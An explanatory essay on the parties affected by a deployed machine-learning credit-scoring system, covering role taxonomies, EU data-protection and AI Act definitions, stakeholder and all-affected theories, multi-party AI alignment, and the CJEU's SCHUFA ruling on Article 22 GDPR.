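# Who Is Affected by a Deployed Machine-Learning System Beyond Its Users

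## The parties around a deployed system

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Its developers choose a general form, such as a decision tree or a neural network, and a procedure for adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters. They run that procedure on records of past cases, called training data, until the function's outputs come close to the known results. Nobody sets the final parameters by hand, so even the developers may not know how a given input leads to a given output, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*.

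A bank's credit-scoring model is a fairly simple case. The bank has records of earlier borrowers' income, age and home address, and of whether they repaid on time. In training, the model learns how income, age and address correlate with repayment. The bank then enters a new applicant's details into the model, which estimates the risk of lending to her.

Deploying a model means putting it to work in a real process. A bank that uses one to assess loan applications also builds an application form, picks a cut-off for the score, and decides what its staff may do with borderline cases. Suppose the model puts an applicant's chance of default at 8 per cent. A bank that refuses everyone above 10 per cent would lend to her, but a bank with a 5 per cent cut-off would not, even if both use the same model and data. What happens to her depends on the whole arrangement, so it makes little sense to ask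 about the effects of the model alone.

The user of a deployed system, around whom software designers usually plan, may be almost unaffected by its output. At a bank, the user may be a teller who types in a loan application, reads the score and moves on to the next customer. If the score is wrong, the applicant can lose the flat she wanted to buy, and she may never learn that she was scored. The earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the system are even further removed from its use.

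### Six roles

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people and organisations that interact with a machine-learning system, or are affected by it, into six roles. Tomsett and colleagues wanted to know to whom such a system should be understandable, and many later writers start from their scheme. They define a system as the model or models together with the training data, the interface and the documentation, which may belong to several owners.

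| Role | Definition | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds the system. "Owners" hold the intellectual property and "implementers" do the work | The bank and its developers, or an outside software company and its staff |
| Operator | Gives the system inputs and directly receives its outputs | The teller |
| Executor | Makes decisions that the system informs | Senior or back-office staff |
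| Decision subject | Anyone whom the executor's decisions affect | The loan applicant |
| Data subject | Anyone whose personal data went into training | Earlier applicants, and probably most people who use financial services |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates the system | Staff of the financial regulator or the financial ombudsman |

In Tomsett and colleagues' account, a deployed system always has creators, operators and executors, and usually has decision subjects. It has data subjects only if the developers trained it on personal data, and examiners only while somebody is inspecting it. A financial regulator that has never inspected the bank's model is not yet an examiner of it. In another of their examples, online advertising, they note that the authorities usually become examiners only after a complaint or a request for information, so the system may have no examiner for long periods.

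The executor is the hardest role to assign at the bank. Tomsett and colleagues assign it to the senior employees who fixed the rule for turning scores into offers, since the teller merely passes on the result. Zednik assigns it to back-office employees who use the score to decide on each application. Both arrangements are plausible, but they treat the applicant differently. In Zednik's bank, somebody considers her case and could depart from the score. In the other bank, senior employees who have never heard of her decided the outcome months earlier, when they chose the cut-off.

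A role describes a person's relation to a particular system, and one person can hold several. A driver with a route-planning app types in the destination, chooses the route and drives it, which makes him operator, executor and decision subject. He may well be a data subject too, if the company trained the app on road users' location data. A judge who consults a risk score before setting bail is both operator and executor. If the defendant appeals, his lawyers may become examiners by scrutinising the decision. At the bank, an applicant who repaid a loan five years ago is probably both a decision subject and a data subject. A teller who applies for a mortgage at her own branch becomes a decision subject of the system she operates.

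Separating these roles reveals conflicts that the term "stakeholders" hides. The applicant would like to know how to change her behaviour to lower her risk score, but the lender worries that an applicant who knows this could game the model. Both concerns are reasonable, and the lender may have grounds to withhold an explanation that would fully satisfy the applicant.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the bank moves its application form online, so the applicant types in her own income and address, submits them and reads the outcome a few seconds later. Is she now an operator?

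An operator is defined as someone who gives the system inputs and directly receives its outputs. The applicant gives inputs, but whether she directly receives outputs depends on what appears on the screen. If she sees her risk score, she has received the model's output. If she sees only the word "declined", she has received the bank's decision, and the model's output went to the bank's software. Tomsett and colleagues' examples support both answers. Their driver, who enters a destination and sees the routes, is an operator. Their website visitor, whose data sets off an auction for advertising space, is only a decision subject, because the website sends the data on and counts as both operator and executor.

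It is simplest to call the online applicant both a user and a decision subject. ("User" is the everyday word for an operator in this sense, and it is safer because "operator" has a different meaning in EU law.) Being a user gains her very little, because she enters her own information but controls neither the cut-off nor the choice of model. A rule that protected only people who are *not* users would exclude her merely because the bank had her enter the data herself.

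In the second case, a hospital doctor enters a patient's data, the system suggests a diagnosis or treatments, the doctor discusses them with the patient, and the patient chooses. Tomsett and colleagues report that they debated who the executor is. The doctor acts on the system's advice, and a medical authority would hold the doctor responsible. But the patient makes the final decision, or a parent, guardian or attorney does if the patient cannot. They eventually list both doctor and patient as executors, and the patient as decision subject as well.

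A patient can be both the subject of a decision and a decision-maker, because treatment involves two decisions. The doctor decides what to offer, and the patient decides whether to accept it. The second decision depends on the first. If the system ranks a treatment low and the doctor never mentions it, the patient cannot choose it. Having the final say therefore does not remove the obligations that the doctor or the software company has to the patient. Similarly, a loan applicant makes the final decision when she signs for a loan at a high rate, but the bank used her score to help decide which loans to offer her.

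### What a role leaves out

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, draw a different lesson from the hospital example. Doctor and patient are both executors, but they need different explanations because only the doctor has medical training. A designer therefore learns little from the label "executor" about what explanation to provide. More generally, they argue, role schemes conflate a person's position, knowledge and needs. Creators are said to want detailed tools for finding faults in individual predictions, but the unstated reason is that creators tend to be experts in machine learning. An auditor may want the same detail without having that expertise. They also object that roles seem fixed, whereas a person's needs change as they get used to a system. They acknowledge that most role schemes allow one person to have several roles.

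Their alternative describes a person's knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge comes in three types:

- formal knowledge is theory of the textbook kind;
- instrumental knowledge is skill with tools;
- personal knowledge is lived experience, along with the values of one's culture.

Suresh and colleagues classify the people around a system by what they know and what they need. Each of three types of knowledge can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from (such as lending) or the social surroundings, which they call the milieu. This makes a grid of nine cells, and one person can occupy several of them. Needs have three levels. The top level contains two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level contains seven more immediate objectives, including improving the model, complying with regulations, learning how one's own data is used and contesting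 a decision. The bottom level contains concrete tasks, such as checking whether a particular prediction is reliable, and one task can serve several objectives. Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability and found that these terms could describe the people and needs in all of them.

A loan refusal could be explained by referring to the components of the model. A fuller explanation would describe the training data and how its make-up could bias the result. Suresh and colleagues would call both incomplete without the milieu, such as past redlining, in which lenders refused whole neighbourhoods, or the trouble that people with criminal records have in finding work. An applicant from a redlined neighbourhood may know more about this context than anyone at the bank, but the six roles have no place for that knowledge. She might want to contest the refusal, and so might lawyers, judges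 and activists.

The objection seems right about explanations, the subject of both papers, because knowing that someone is a decision subject does not settle what to tell her. It is weaker when the question is what she is owed. A loan officer and an applicant might know the same things about lending, distrust the model equally and both want to check one prediction. They would have the same position on the grid, even though the officer has just refused the applicant a loan. Only their roles distinguish them, and those roles determine who has to justify the refusal to whom. The six roles are therefore the better starting point for questions about duties, while Suresh and colleagues' vocabulary helps in carrying out some of those duties.

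### The same people in legal terms

Two of the six labels need changing before they can be used alongside legal texts. The worse one is "data subject". Tomsett and colleagues reserve it for people whose personal data trained the system. In the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, it means any identifiable person whose data somebody processes. A first-time applicant is therefore not a data subject in the 2018 scheme, but she becomes one in law as soon as the bank receives her form. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) add to the confusion by calling the person the data is about the "data subject" and the person a model makes decisions about the "model subject". They note that the two may or may not be the same individual. It is clearer to call someone whose personal data trained the model a "training-data subject"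 and to keep "data subject" for its legal meaning, which covers both applicants and earlier borrowers.

The 2018 definition of "decision subject" is too broad. When the bank refuses an applicant, the refusal also affects the applicant's children, so the definition would include them. In the narrower sense, a decision subject is a person *about whom* somebody makes a decision using the system's output, which at the bank means only the applicant.

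The main parties defined in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems, are organisations. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study of the Act's definitions, identifies six primary categories of actor, and two matter most here. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, but people who use one for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

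If the bank buys its scoring model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank's own team builds the model for use in-house, the bank is both. The bank is also both if a contractor writes all the code but the bank puts the system into service under its own name. The contractor is then neither, although Tomsett and colleagues would clearly call it a creator.

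The teller and the back-office staff have no separate status in this scheme, because they act for the deployer. The law affects them through their employer. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The online applicant is not a deployer, even if she enters the data herself, because she is applying for her own loan. The Act can still cover her, since Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the list of those it covers includes "affected persons that are located in the Union". That list has no separate entry for training-data subjects. The copy of the Act on Springlex shows that "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and several others, so the bank is legally an operator but its teller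 is not.

### The GDPR and the AI Act in late 2026

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data by any technology, and the bank must already comply with it for both applicants and earlier borrowers. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers AI systems whether or not they involve personal data, and it places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones. Those duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. Credit assessment belongs to the first group, according to the National Law Review, and its duties had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market or in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems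 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that deploys its model before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. A separate amendment to the GDPR, which would among other things address the training of AI models, has not become law. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, who cites the German news site netzpolitik.org. The institutions will then negotiate, and the existing GDPR stands until they adopt a text.

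## What it means to be affected

The six roles cover people with a definite place in the bank's lending process. They leave out a competing lender nearby and a household beside the data centre where the model runs. Either may be an affected party, meaning a person, group or organisation whose interests a system's behaviour changes or puts at risk. Whether the bank owes them anything is a separate question, which business ethicists and democratic theorists were debating long before anyone asked it about machine learning.

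### Affected, interested, subject and wronged

A person's interests are whatever makes her life go better or worse, such as her health, income or privacy. The bank's model affects her if it improves or harms one of these, or changes her risk of losing it. Judging this means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the model leads the bank to refuse an applicant whom its old loan officers would also have refused. The refusal affects her, but the switch from officers to a model does not. Some disagreements about whether a system affects people arise because each side compares it with a different alternative.

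Most adults, including those who will never deal with this bank, have an interest in fair access to credit. This interest makes it possible for the model to affect them, but does not show that the model does.

A person is subject to an authority that can give her orders and expects her to obey. The teller is subject to the bank, and a defendant is subject to the judge who sets bail. The loan applicant is not subject to the bank because it cannot tell her what to do, even though refusing her a loan may affect her far more than any order affects the teller.

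To wrong someone is to fail in a duty owed to her. A bank that reads an applicant's medical records without permission wrongs her even if it lends her everything she asked for. If it instead turns her down for good reasons after a fair assessment, it may ruin her plans without wronging her.

### Stakeholders

In business ethics, affected parties are usually called "stakeholders", a term that R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) made standard. Freeman defines a stakeholder as any group or individual that can affect whether an organisation achieves its objectives, or that is affected by its pursuit of them. The first half of this definition includes people whom the organisation may never affect. For example, a hacker who could shut down a bank's scoring service is a stakeholder simply because he could do that. Freeman was writing for managers, who have practical reasons to watch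 both groups.

A manager who applies this definition ends up with a very long list. Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood offered a way to sort it in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997). They look for three attributes:

- power, the ability to impose one's will on the organisation through force, money or reputation;
- legitimacy, which a claim has when people generally accept it as proper;
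- urgency, which a claim has when delay is costly and the matter is important to the claimant.

Managers will give more attention to a party that has more of the attributes. Mitchell, Agle and Wood name each combination of attributes, and the parties around the bank's model fit several of them.

| Party | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that has opened an inquiry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitive |
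| Regulator with no inquiry open | Yes | Yes | No | Dominant |
| Hacker demanding a ransom | Yes | No | Yes | Dangerous |
| Refused applicant about to lose a flat | No | Yes | Yes | Dependent |
| Earlier borrower whose records trained the model | No | Yes | No | Discretionary |

A manager who followed the ranking would deal with the hacker first and the earlier borrower, who is a training-data subject, last. Her claim looks legitimate, since the bank built the model partly from her records. But she has no power over the bank, and she cannot press a claim urgently if she does not know she has one.

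Her position could change quickly. If a newspaper revealed that the bank had trained the model on customers' pharmacy payments, thousands of earlier borrowers might complain at once, and a regulator might take up their case. They would then have urgency and, through the regulator, power, but the bank's conduct towards them would not have changed. The three-part test is therefore a poor guide to what the bank owes people. Mitchell, Agle and Wood offered it mainly to explain whose claims managers notice, and it is quite plausible for that purpose. It predicts that organisations will neglect people who have legitimate claims but are quiet and weak.

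*Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined the instruction files that open-source projects write for AI coding agents and recorded whom their ethical passages mention. Most mention the developers working with the agent, the project's maintainers or its community. Users of the software appear less often, and society and the environment least of all. Fairness is an exception, because 63 per cent of the files that address it mention end users, mostly in connection with accessibility and translation. A mention is only weak evidence of how a project treats people, but the writers of these files mostly had in mind people close to the project.

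### Two principles about who gets a say

Democratic theorists came to the subject through the boundary problem, the question of who should be entitled to take part in which decisions. A group cannot settle this by voting, because it would first have to know who may vote. One answer goes back to a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. In the modern version, as Fung and Gray put it in *The All-Affected Principle*, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

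The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (Andrić 2020) defines it as the view that a person should be entitled to take part in a democratic decision if and only if she is subject to it. The principle appeals to the idea of self-government. The state claims a right to command people and to punish them if they disobey, so those people should have a share in deciding what it commands. On this view, foreigners whom a law merely inconveniences have no such claim to a share in the decision.

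Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), objects that the all-subjected principle leaves out too many people. A government that sets a fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but affects every foreign crew that works the same waters. Defenders of the principle also disagree about what being subject means. Beckman, in *The Boundaries of Democracy* (2022), takes it to mean being under an authority that exists in fact, and he applies the idea to workplaces, clubs and families as well as to states. Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022) includes papers from both camps. In it, Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius argue that no available account of who is "subject" to a law is adequate, while David Miller rejects both principles and starts instead from political equality and solidarity.

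The choice matters a good deal at the bank. Under Beckman's version, the teller has a strong case for a say in how the bank uses the model, because the bank directs her work. The applicant has a much weaker case, because she can try another lender. Her case is stronger if every lender uses the same model, or if a welfare office she cannot avoid is scoring her. The all-affected principle gives the applicant a say even if she can go elsewhere, and it gives one to a great many other people too.

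It may be unnecessary to pick one principle for every purpose. Rainer Bauböck, whose theory Pellegrino reviews, keeps three grounds for inclusion (affected interests, subjection to law, and a stake in membership) and assigns them to different kinds of political body. Laura Valentini, who lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but could not vote in it, suggests another ground in Fung and Gray's volume. She thinks she was entitled to some influence because she helped to sustain the country's cooperative arrangements, and that being affected was not enough by itself. Her idea fits training-data subjects rather well. The model may never affect the earlier borrower again, but it could not exist without records like hers. The fit is imperfect because the borrower did not knowingly take part in anything.

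### From being affected to having a say

The argument for the all-affected principle has several steps, and writers often run them together.

1. Everyone's interests matter, and matter equally.
2. A decision can advance or set back the interests of people who did not make it.
3. People are usually the best judges of their own interests, and decision-makers tend to favour themselves.
4. A decision made without the people it affects is therefore likely to misjudge or neglect their interests.
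5. Giving those people influence is the best available protection against this.
6. So the decision-maker owes them a say.

Goodin relies on the third step when he moves from affected interests to affected people. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he notes that the principle, strictly speaking, concerns interests, and that the usual way to include someone's interests is to give that person a vote. For people who cannot judge or act for themselves, such as young children, he accepts a guardian instead.

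A second argument for giving affected people a say does not depend on it improving decisions. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) describes the basic intuition that people should want a say in whatever significantly affects their lives, because without one they are at the mercy of forces they can barely control. On this view, an applicant who has no say has lost something even if the bank guesses her interests perfectly.

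The first two steps are hard to deny, but the fifth is much more doubtful. Anna Stilz, another contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, points out that a minority can have a vote and still lose every time. Navajo people in the United States can vote in federal elections, but they are too few to defend their interests by voting, and firm rights might protect them better. Joseph Carens similarly thinks that in immigration, the content of a decision usually matters more than who took part in it. An applicant whom the bank rejects because of her ethnicity needs a law against discrimination more than a seat on the bank's model committee.

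Applying the argument to a private bank takes a further step, because Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its best-known modern formulation in 1970, was writing about governments. Most of the contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend it to companies, arguing that a company's decisions can change people's lives as much as a law can. Stilz disagrees here too, arguing that churches, universities and corporations can govern themselves legitimately without being democracies. Her objection seems right about voting, but it has less force against weaker kinds of influence, such as a duty to listen to those affected.

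### Is everyone affected?

One difficulty with consulting everyone a decision affects is that nobody can say who they are until the decision has been made. Suppose the bank currently refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10 per cent, and is considering a 5 per cent cut-off. If it keeps the old rule, nobody's position changes, so nobody was entitled to take part in the decision. If it adopts the new one, applicants between 5 and 10 per cent are refused loans they would have received, so they should have been consulted.

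Goodin thinks this makes the principle incoherent if "affected" means *actually* affected, so he takes it to mean *possibly* affected. His version takes the status quo as the baseline and includes everyone for whom any available option would make a difference. Applicants between 5 and 10 per cent are then included, whatever the bank eventually does.

But somebody also chose which options to consider. The bank could have considered dropping home addresses from the model, or giving up mortgages altogether, and each possibility adds more people to the list. In his 2011 paper, Goodin argues that the principle covers everyone probably affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda", which he takes to mean nearly everyone in the world. He accepts that this wrongly includes a few people, since those with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out,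 though he concedes that this fails if their votes are not random. Because a worldwide electorate is out of reach, he suggests compensation under international law as second best. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that a principle that includes everybody cannot serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries.

The bank's problem is more manageable because it is choosing a cut-off, not a permanent electorate. It can list the options it is actually considering and work out whose position each would change. Part of Goodin's worry remains, because whoever writes the list controls who counts. If nobody at the bank proposes dropping home addresses, people from poor neighbourhoods will not appear as affected by the choice. For reasons like this, several of Fung and Gray's contributors want the principle to follow power,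 including the power to keep an option from being considered.

Even a fixed list of options can affect a very large number of people, most of them slightly. One remedy is a threshold that gives a person a say only if the decision affects something important, such as her livelihood, home or basic rights. This excludes a customer who waits two seconds longer for a web page but includes the mortgage applicant. It also excludes people who each lose a little when the total loss is large, so a bank that overcharged a million customers by a pound each might not owe any of them a say.

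Another remedy is to give people influence in proportion to their stake. Angell and Huseby (2020) defend weighting votes this way in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* finds that proportional influence suits the idea of democracy as adding up interests, because it accounts for the strength of each interest. Parent–teacher associations already do something similar by admitting a school's parents but not the rest of the town.

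Giving people influence in proportion to their stakes accounts for the strength of their interests, but it does not guarantee protection for a small group. Suppose a stricter cut-off would reduce the well-being of ten applicants by 100 units each, and would raise that of 2,000 savers by one unit each through slightly higher interest. The savers would win by 2,000 to 10 if votes were equal, and still by 2,000 to 1,000 if votes were weighted by stake. The applicants would win the weighted vote only if each had more than 200 units at stake.

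Giving people influence in proportion to their stake requires rules that counteract ordinary bargaining. Thomas Christiano, in Fung and Gray's volume, observes that the party with more at stake usually has less bargaining power because its alternatives are worse. An applicant who needs the mortgage to avoid eviction will accept almost any terms, whereas the bank can wait for the next customer.

The least demanding remedy is to consider affected people's interests without giving them a vote. Fung and Gray describe "passive" forms of influence, such as a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choices will affect others. Valentini thinks decision-makers should take affected interests into account almost everywhere, even though being affected does not entitle a person to share in the decision. This remedy can cover thousands of people, including people nobody can identify, which is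 a great advantage. But the bank would be judging its own effects on others, which is the problem raised by the third step of the argument above.

### Effects that create no claim

Suppose a bank has money for one more mortgage and two people apply. The applicant who is refused is badly affected, but if the bank chose fairly, it is hard to see what she could complain about. The same is true of a shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* raises the general problem that arguments that start from the fact that people are affected fail to specify what is wrong with affecting them.

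An applicant who loses a mortgage to someone else has no claim to the mortgage, but she does have a claim that the bank compare the two of them on fair terms. If the model marked her down for her postcode because of old lending patterns there, she has a complaint that someone rejected on fair terms lacks. Somebody must look at how the model works to find out whether it did. Fung and Gray suggest a modest use of the all-affected principle that fits this case. When a decision harms the important interests of someone who had no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate. The investigation may show that the real problem is discrimination, or that there is no problem.

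In some competitions, losers may be owed more than fair rules. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, a lottery respects both claims by giving each person the same chance. A ranking model always gives the good to whoever scores slightly higher. This objection to ranking is strong for a council flat, to which both families may have a claim, but weaker for a commercial mortgage, because applicants ordinarily have no claim to a bank's money.

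### Six parties at the bank

Most of the difficulty in applying these ideas lies in the details, so it helps to run them on particular parties.

| Party | Affected by the model? | Subject to the bank? | Likely claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Yes, often badly | No, unless she has no other lender | Fair assessment |
| Applicant who got the loan | Yes, usually for the better | Only to the terms she signs | Fair assessment and honest terms |
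| Rival lender | Yes, through competition | No | None, if the bank competes fairly |
| Household beside the data centre | Yes, but the model's share is tiny | No | Mainly against the data centre |
| Future applicant | Probably | Not yet | Consideration now |
| Ecosystem | It can be damaged | No | Depends on whether nature can have claims |

The successful applicant is affected too, though people tend to overlook her because they hear "affected" as "harmed". If the bank's funds are limited, she has the loan partly because somebody else does not. A proposal to loosen or tighten the rule can threaten or protect her interests as well as the refused applicant's, and the possibly-affected test includes both. The loan may also leave her worse off if the model underestimated her risk and she cannot repay it.

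The rival lender may lose its safest borrowers to the bank and receive applications from everyone the bank turned away. These effects are substantial but are ordinary results of competition. The rival's position changes if the bank gained its advantage by using data unlawfully, because the competition was then unfair.

Noise from cooling equipment and pressure on local water or electricity do harm the household. But the data centre runs thousands of workloads, and switching off one credit model would make no difference the household could notice. Melissa Lane, also in Fung and Gray's volume, makes a related point about climate change, to which so many actions contribute over so long a time that no one can trace a given harm to a given decision. She concludes that the people worst affected still have a right to greater influence. Here, that would mean influence over the data centre and the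 authority that licensed it, with the bank sharing responsibility as one customer among many.

The bank's lending decisions also shape its later models. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a mistake about some group can stay in the records and count against later applicants from that group. Someone who will apply in three years is normally alive already, and the only obstacle to hearing from her is that nobody knows who she is, so a consumer organisation could speak for people in her position. People not yet born are harder to include. Goodin argues that personal guardians would know and care too little about distant generations, and that fixed duties written into public policy would protect them better.

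The definition of an affected party covers persons, groups and organisations, so it excludes the ecosystem. Mitchell, Agle and Wood, discussing the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, counted marine mammals, birds and the natural environment as dependent stakeholders, whose claims only the state government and the courts could enforce. *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory* argues instead that the theory is about the interests of people involved with a business, and that managers must take account of nature for ethical reasons that the theory cannot supply. The second view is clearer. Fishermen who depend on a river are affected parties if a data centre drains it, but whether the river matters apart from them is a question about the value of nature, which widening the word "stakeholder" does not answer.

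### When users and others want different things

These debates reached AI research through alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the right goals or values. One example is the question of what an AI assistant should do when a loan officer asks it to search an applicant's social media for signs of illness. The officer is the user, and the applicant will never see the exchange.

If alignment means doing what the user intends, the system should run the search. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares intentions with other possible targets for alignment, including instructions, preferences and interests, mostly for a single person with a single system. He then argues that when people in a society disagree about morality, the task is to find fair principles they can still endorse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explicitly includes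 other parties, treating alignment as a relation between the AI agent, its user, its developer and society.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, treat alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticise two common standards, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless", for giving too little guidance when a system has to deal with several parties. An instruction to be helpful does not settle whether to help the officer or the applicant, and nearly any choice harms somebody a little. They also think both standards have the wrong kind of justification, because a system's operation has to be justifiable to the people it affects. They propose aligning systems with principles that come out of a fair process instead. The officer's wishes would then have no automatic priority in a conflict. The assistant should follow a principle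 that could also be justified to the applicant, and a principle allowing secret searches for information about her health is unlikely to meet that standard.

This leaves open how much weight each claim gets. Gabriel partly answers this in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), at least for AI that helps run a society's basic institutions. He argues that such systems must support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. If credit counts as a basic institution, a lender could not defend its model merely by showing that the average customer gained.

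*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that every individual and community affected by AI has a right to help shape and govern it. It gives four reasons, which are democratic legitimacy, justice for minorities who are poorly represented in large datasets, people's ability to form their own views, and society's collective role in producing the data. The last reason would give people whose data was used for training a claim even if no model ever scored them. The paper distinguishes this right from a right to contest a single decision, because it extends to a system's objectives, its data and the risks it may run.

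Mushkani and colleagues describe four levels of public control. At the lowest, people are consumers who can fill in a feedback form. The next three levels are, in ascending order, systems that companies run with some public input, systems under government control, and systems that citizens control through bodies such as data trusts and assemblies. Mediation panels would handle disputes between users and other people. Local AI councils would start as advisers and might later gain authority to make decisions. In medicine and aviation, communities would set the aims and specialists would decide the technical details. Mushkani and colleagues object to leaving the matter to consumer choice because markets overlook people without purchasing power. They think state regulation is compatible with their scheme, and they admit that local bodies can have biases of their own.

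Their proposal has the same strengths and problems as the all-affected principle. It addresses the risk that a bank will judge its own effects too kindly, but a right for everyone affected needs some limit on who counts, for the reasons Goodin gave. It also gives more guidance on where a dispute should go than on who should win it. An assembly with many borrowers and few people from redlined neighbourhoods could still approve a model that treats people in those neighbourhoods badly.

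*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* argues that because real agreement among everyone affected takes a lot of time and resources, an AI system should use quicker methods to approximate the agreement that rational parties would reach. Given the loan officer's request, the assistant would work out what the officer and the applicant could both accept, and act on that. This could protect many people who will never attend an assembly. However, while the applicant's interests would be considered, she would have no vote and would have to rely on the system's estimate of what she would have agreed to.

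## People about whom a system decides

A decision subject is a person about whom somebody makes a decision using a system's output. The term "decision" is hard to apply because there are usually several steps between the data and how the person is treated. When an outside company supplies a bank's risk estimates, those steps are also split between firms.

In the ordinary sense, an organisation decides about a person when it settles how to treat her and could have treated her differently. A lender that estimates an applicant's chance of default at 8 per cent decides about her only when it applies a cut-off to that estimate. In this sense, she is a decision subject whether the refusal comes from a committee or an automated system. EU law gives special protection against only some decisions, so a decision subject may not have that protection.

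### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. The Court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based "solely" on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

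The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, relying on recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, which gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so whether it applies depends on how much a human does. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) summarises guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which require human involvement to be meaningful and exclude "a token review". Otherwise a company could avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each decision without considering it.

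A legal effect changes a person's rights or contractual status, as when an authority refuses her a social benefit. The GDPR does not list similarly significant effects, but the examples in recital 71 indicate how serious an effect must be. Article 22 does not cover, for example, a bank's software automatically choosing the picture on a customer's card.

A decision that meets all three conditions is still lawful under any of three exceptions:

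- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, she must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

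A bank that refuses loans online would probably rely on the first exception, and the difficulty would be showing that automating the decision is "necessary". Automation is cheaper and faster, but if staff could read the applications, it is not obvious that the bank needs it.

Article 22 is worded as a "right", but the CJEU called it a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody invokes it. The rule therefore also protects people who do not know they have the right. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention.

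### When one firm scores and another refuses

SCHUFA sells scores that estimate how likely a consumer is to make her payments. It places her in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the proceedings, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

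The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the firm receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring met the second condition, that the decision be based solely on automated processing, because it was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The third condition was that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Here the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

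A second argument was that, on SCHUFA's view, OQ would lose a protection she would have had against a single firm, because two firms had divided the work. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, she could not demand the details of the scoring from SCHUFA, and the lender generally does not have them. This seems to me the better argument, since the first depends on stretching an undefined word.

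The ruling allows a credit score of this kind only under one of the three exceptions, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that it did, because the German provision regulates the use of scores, not their calculation. Authorities elsewhere have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. According to PPC Land, Austria's regulator ruled automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

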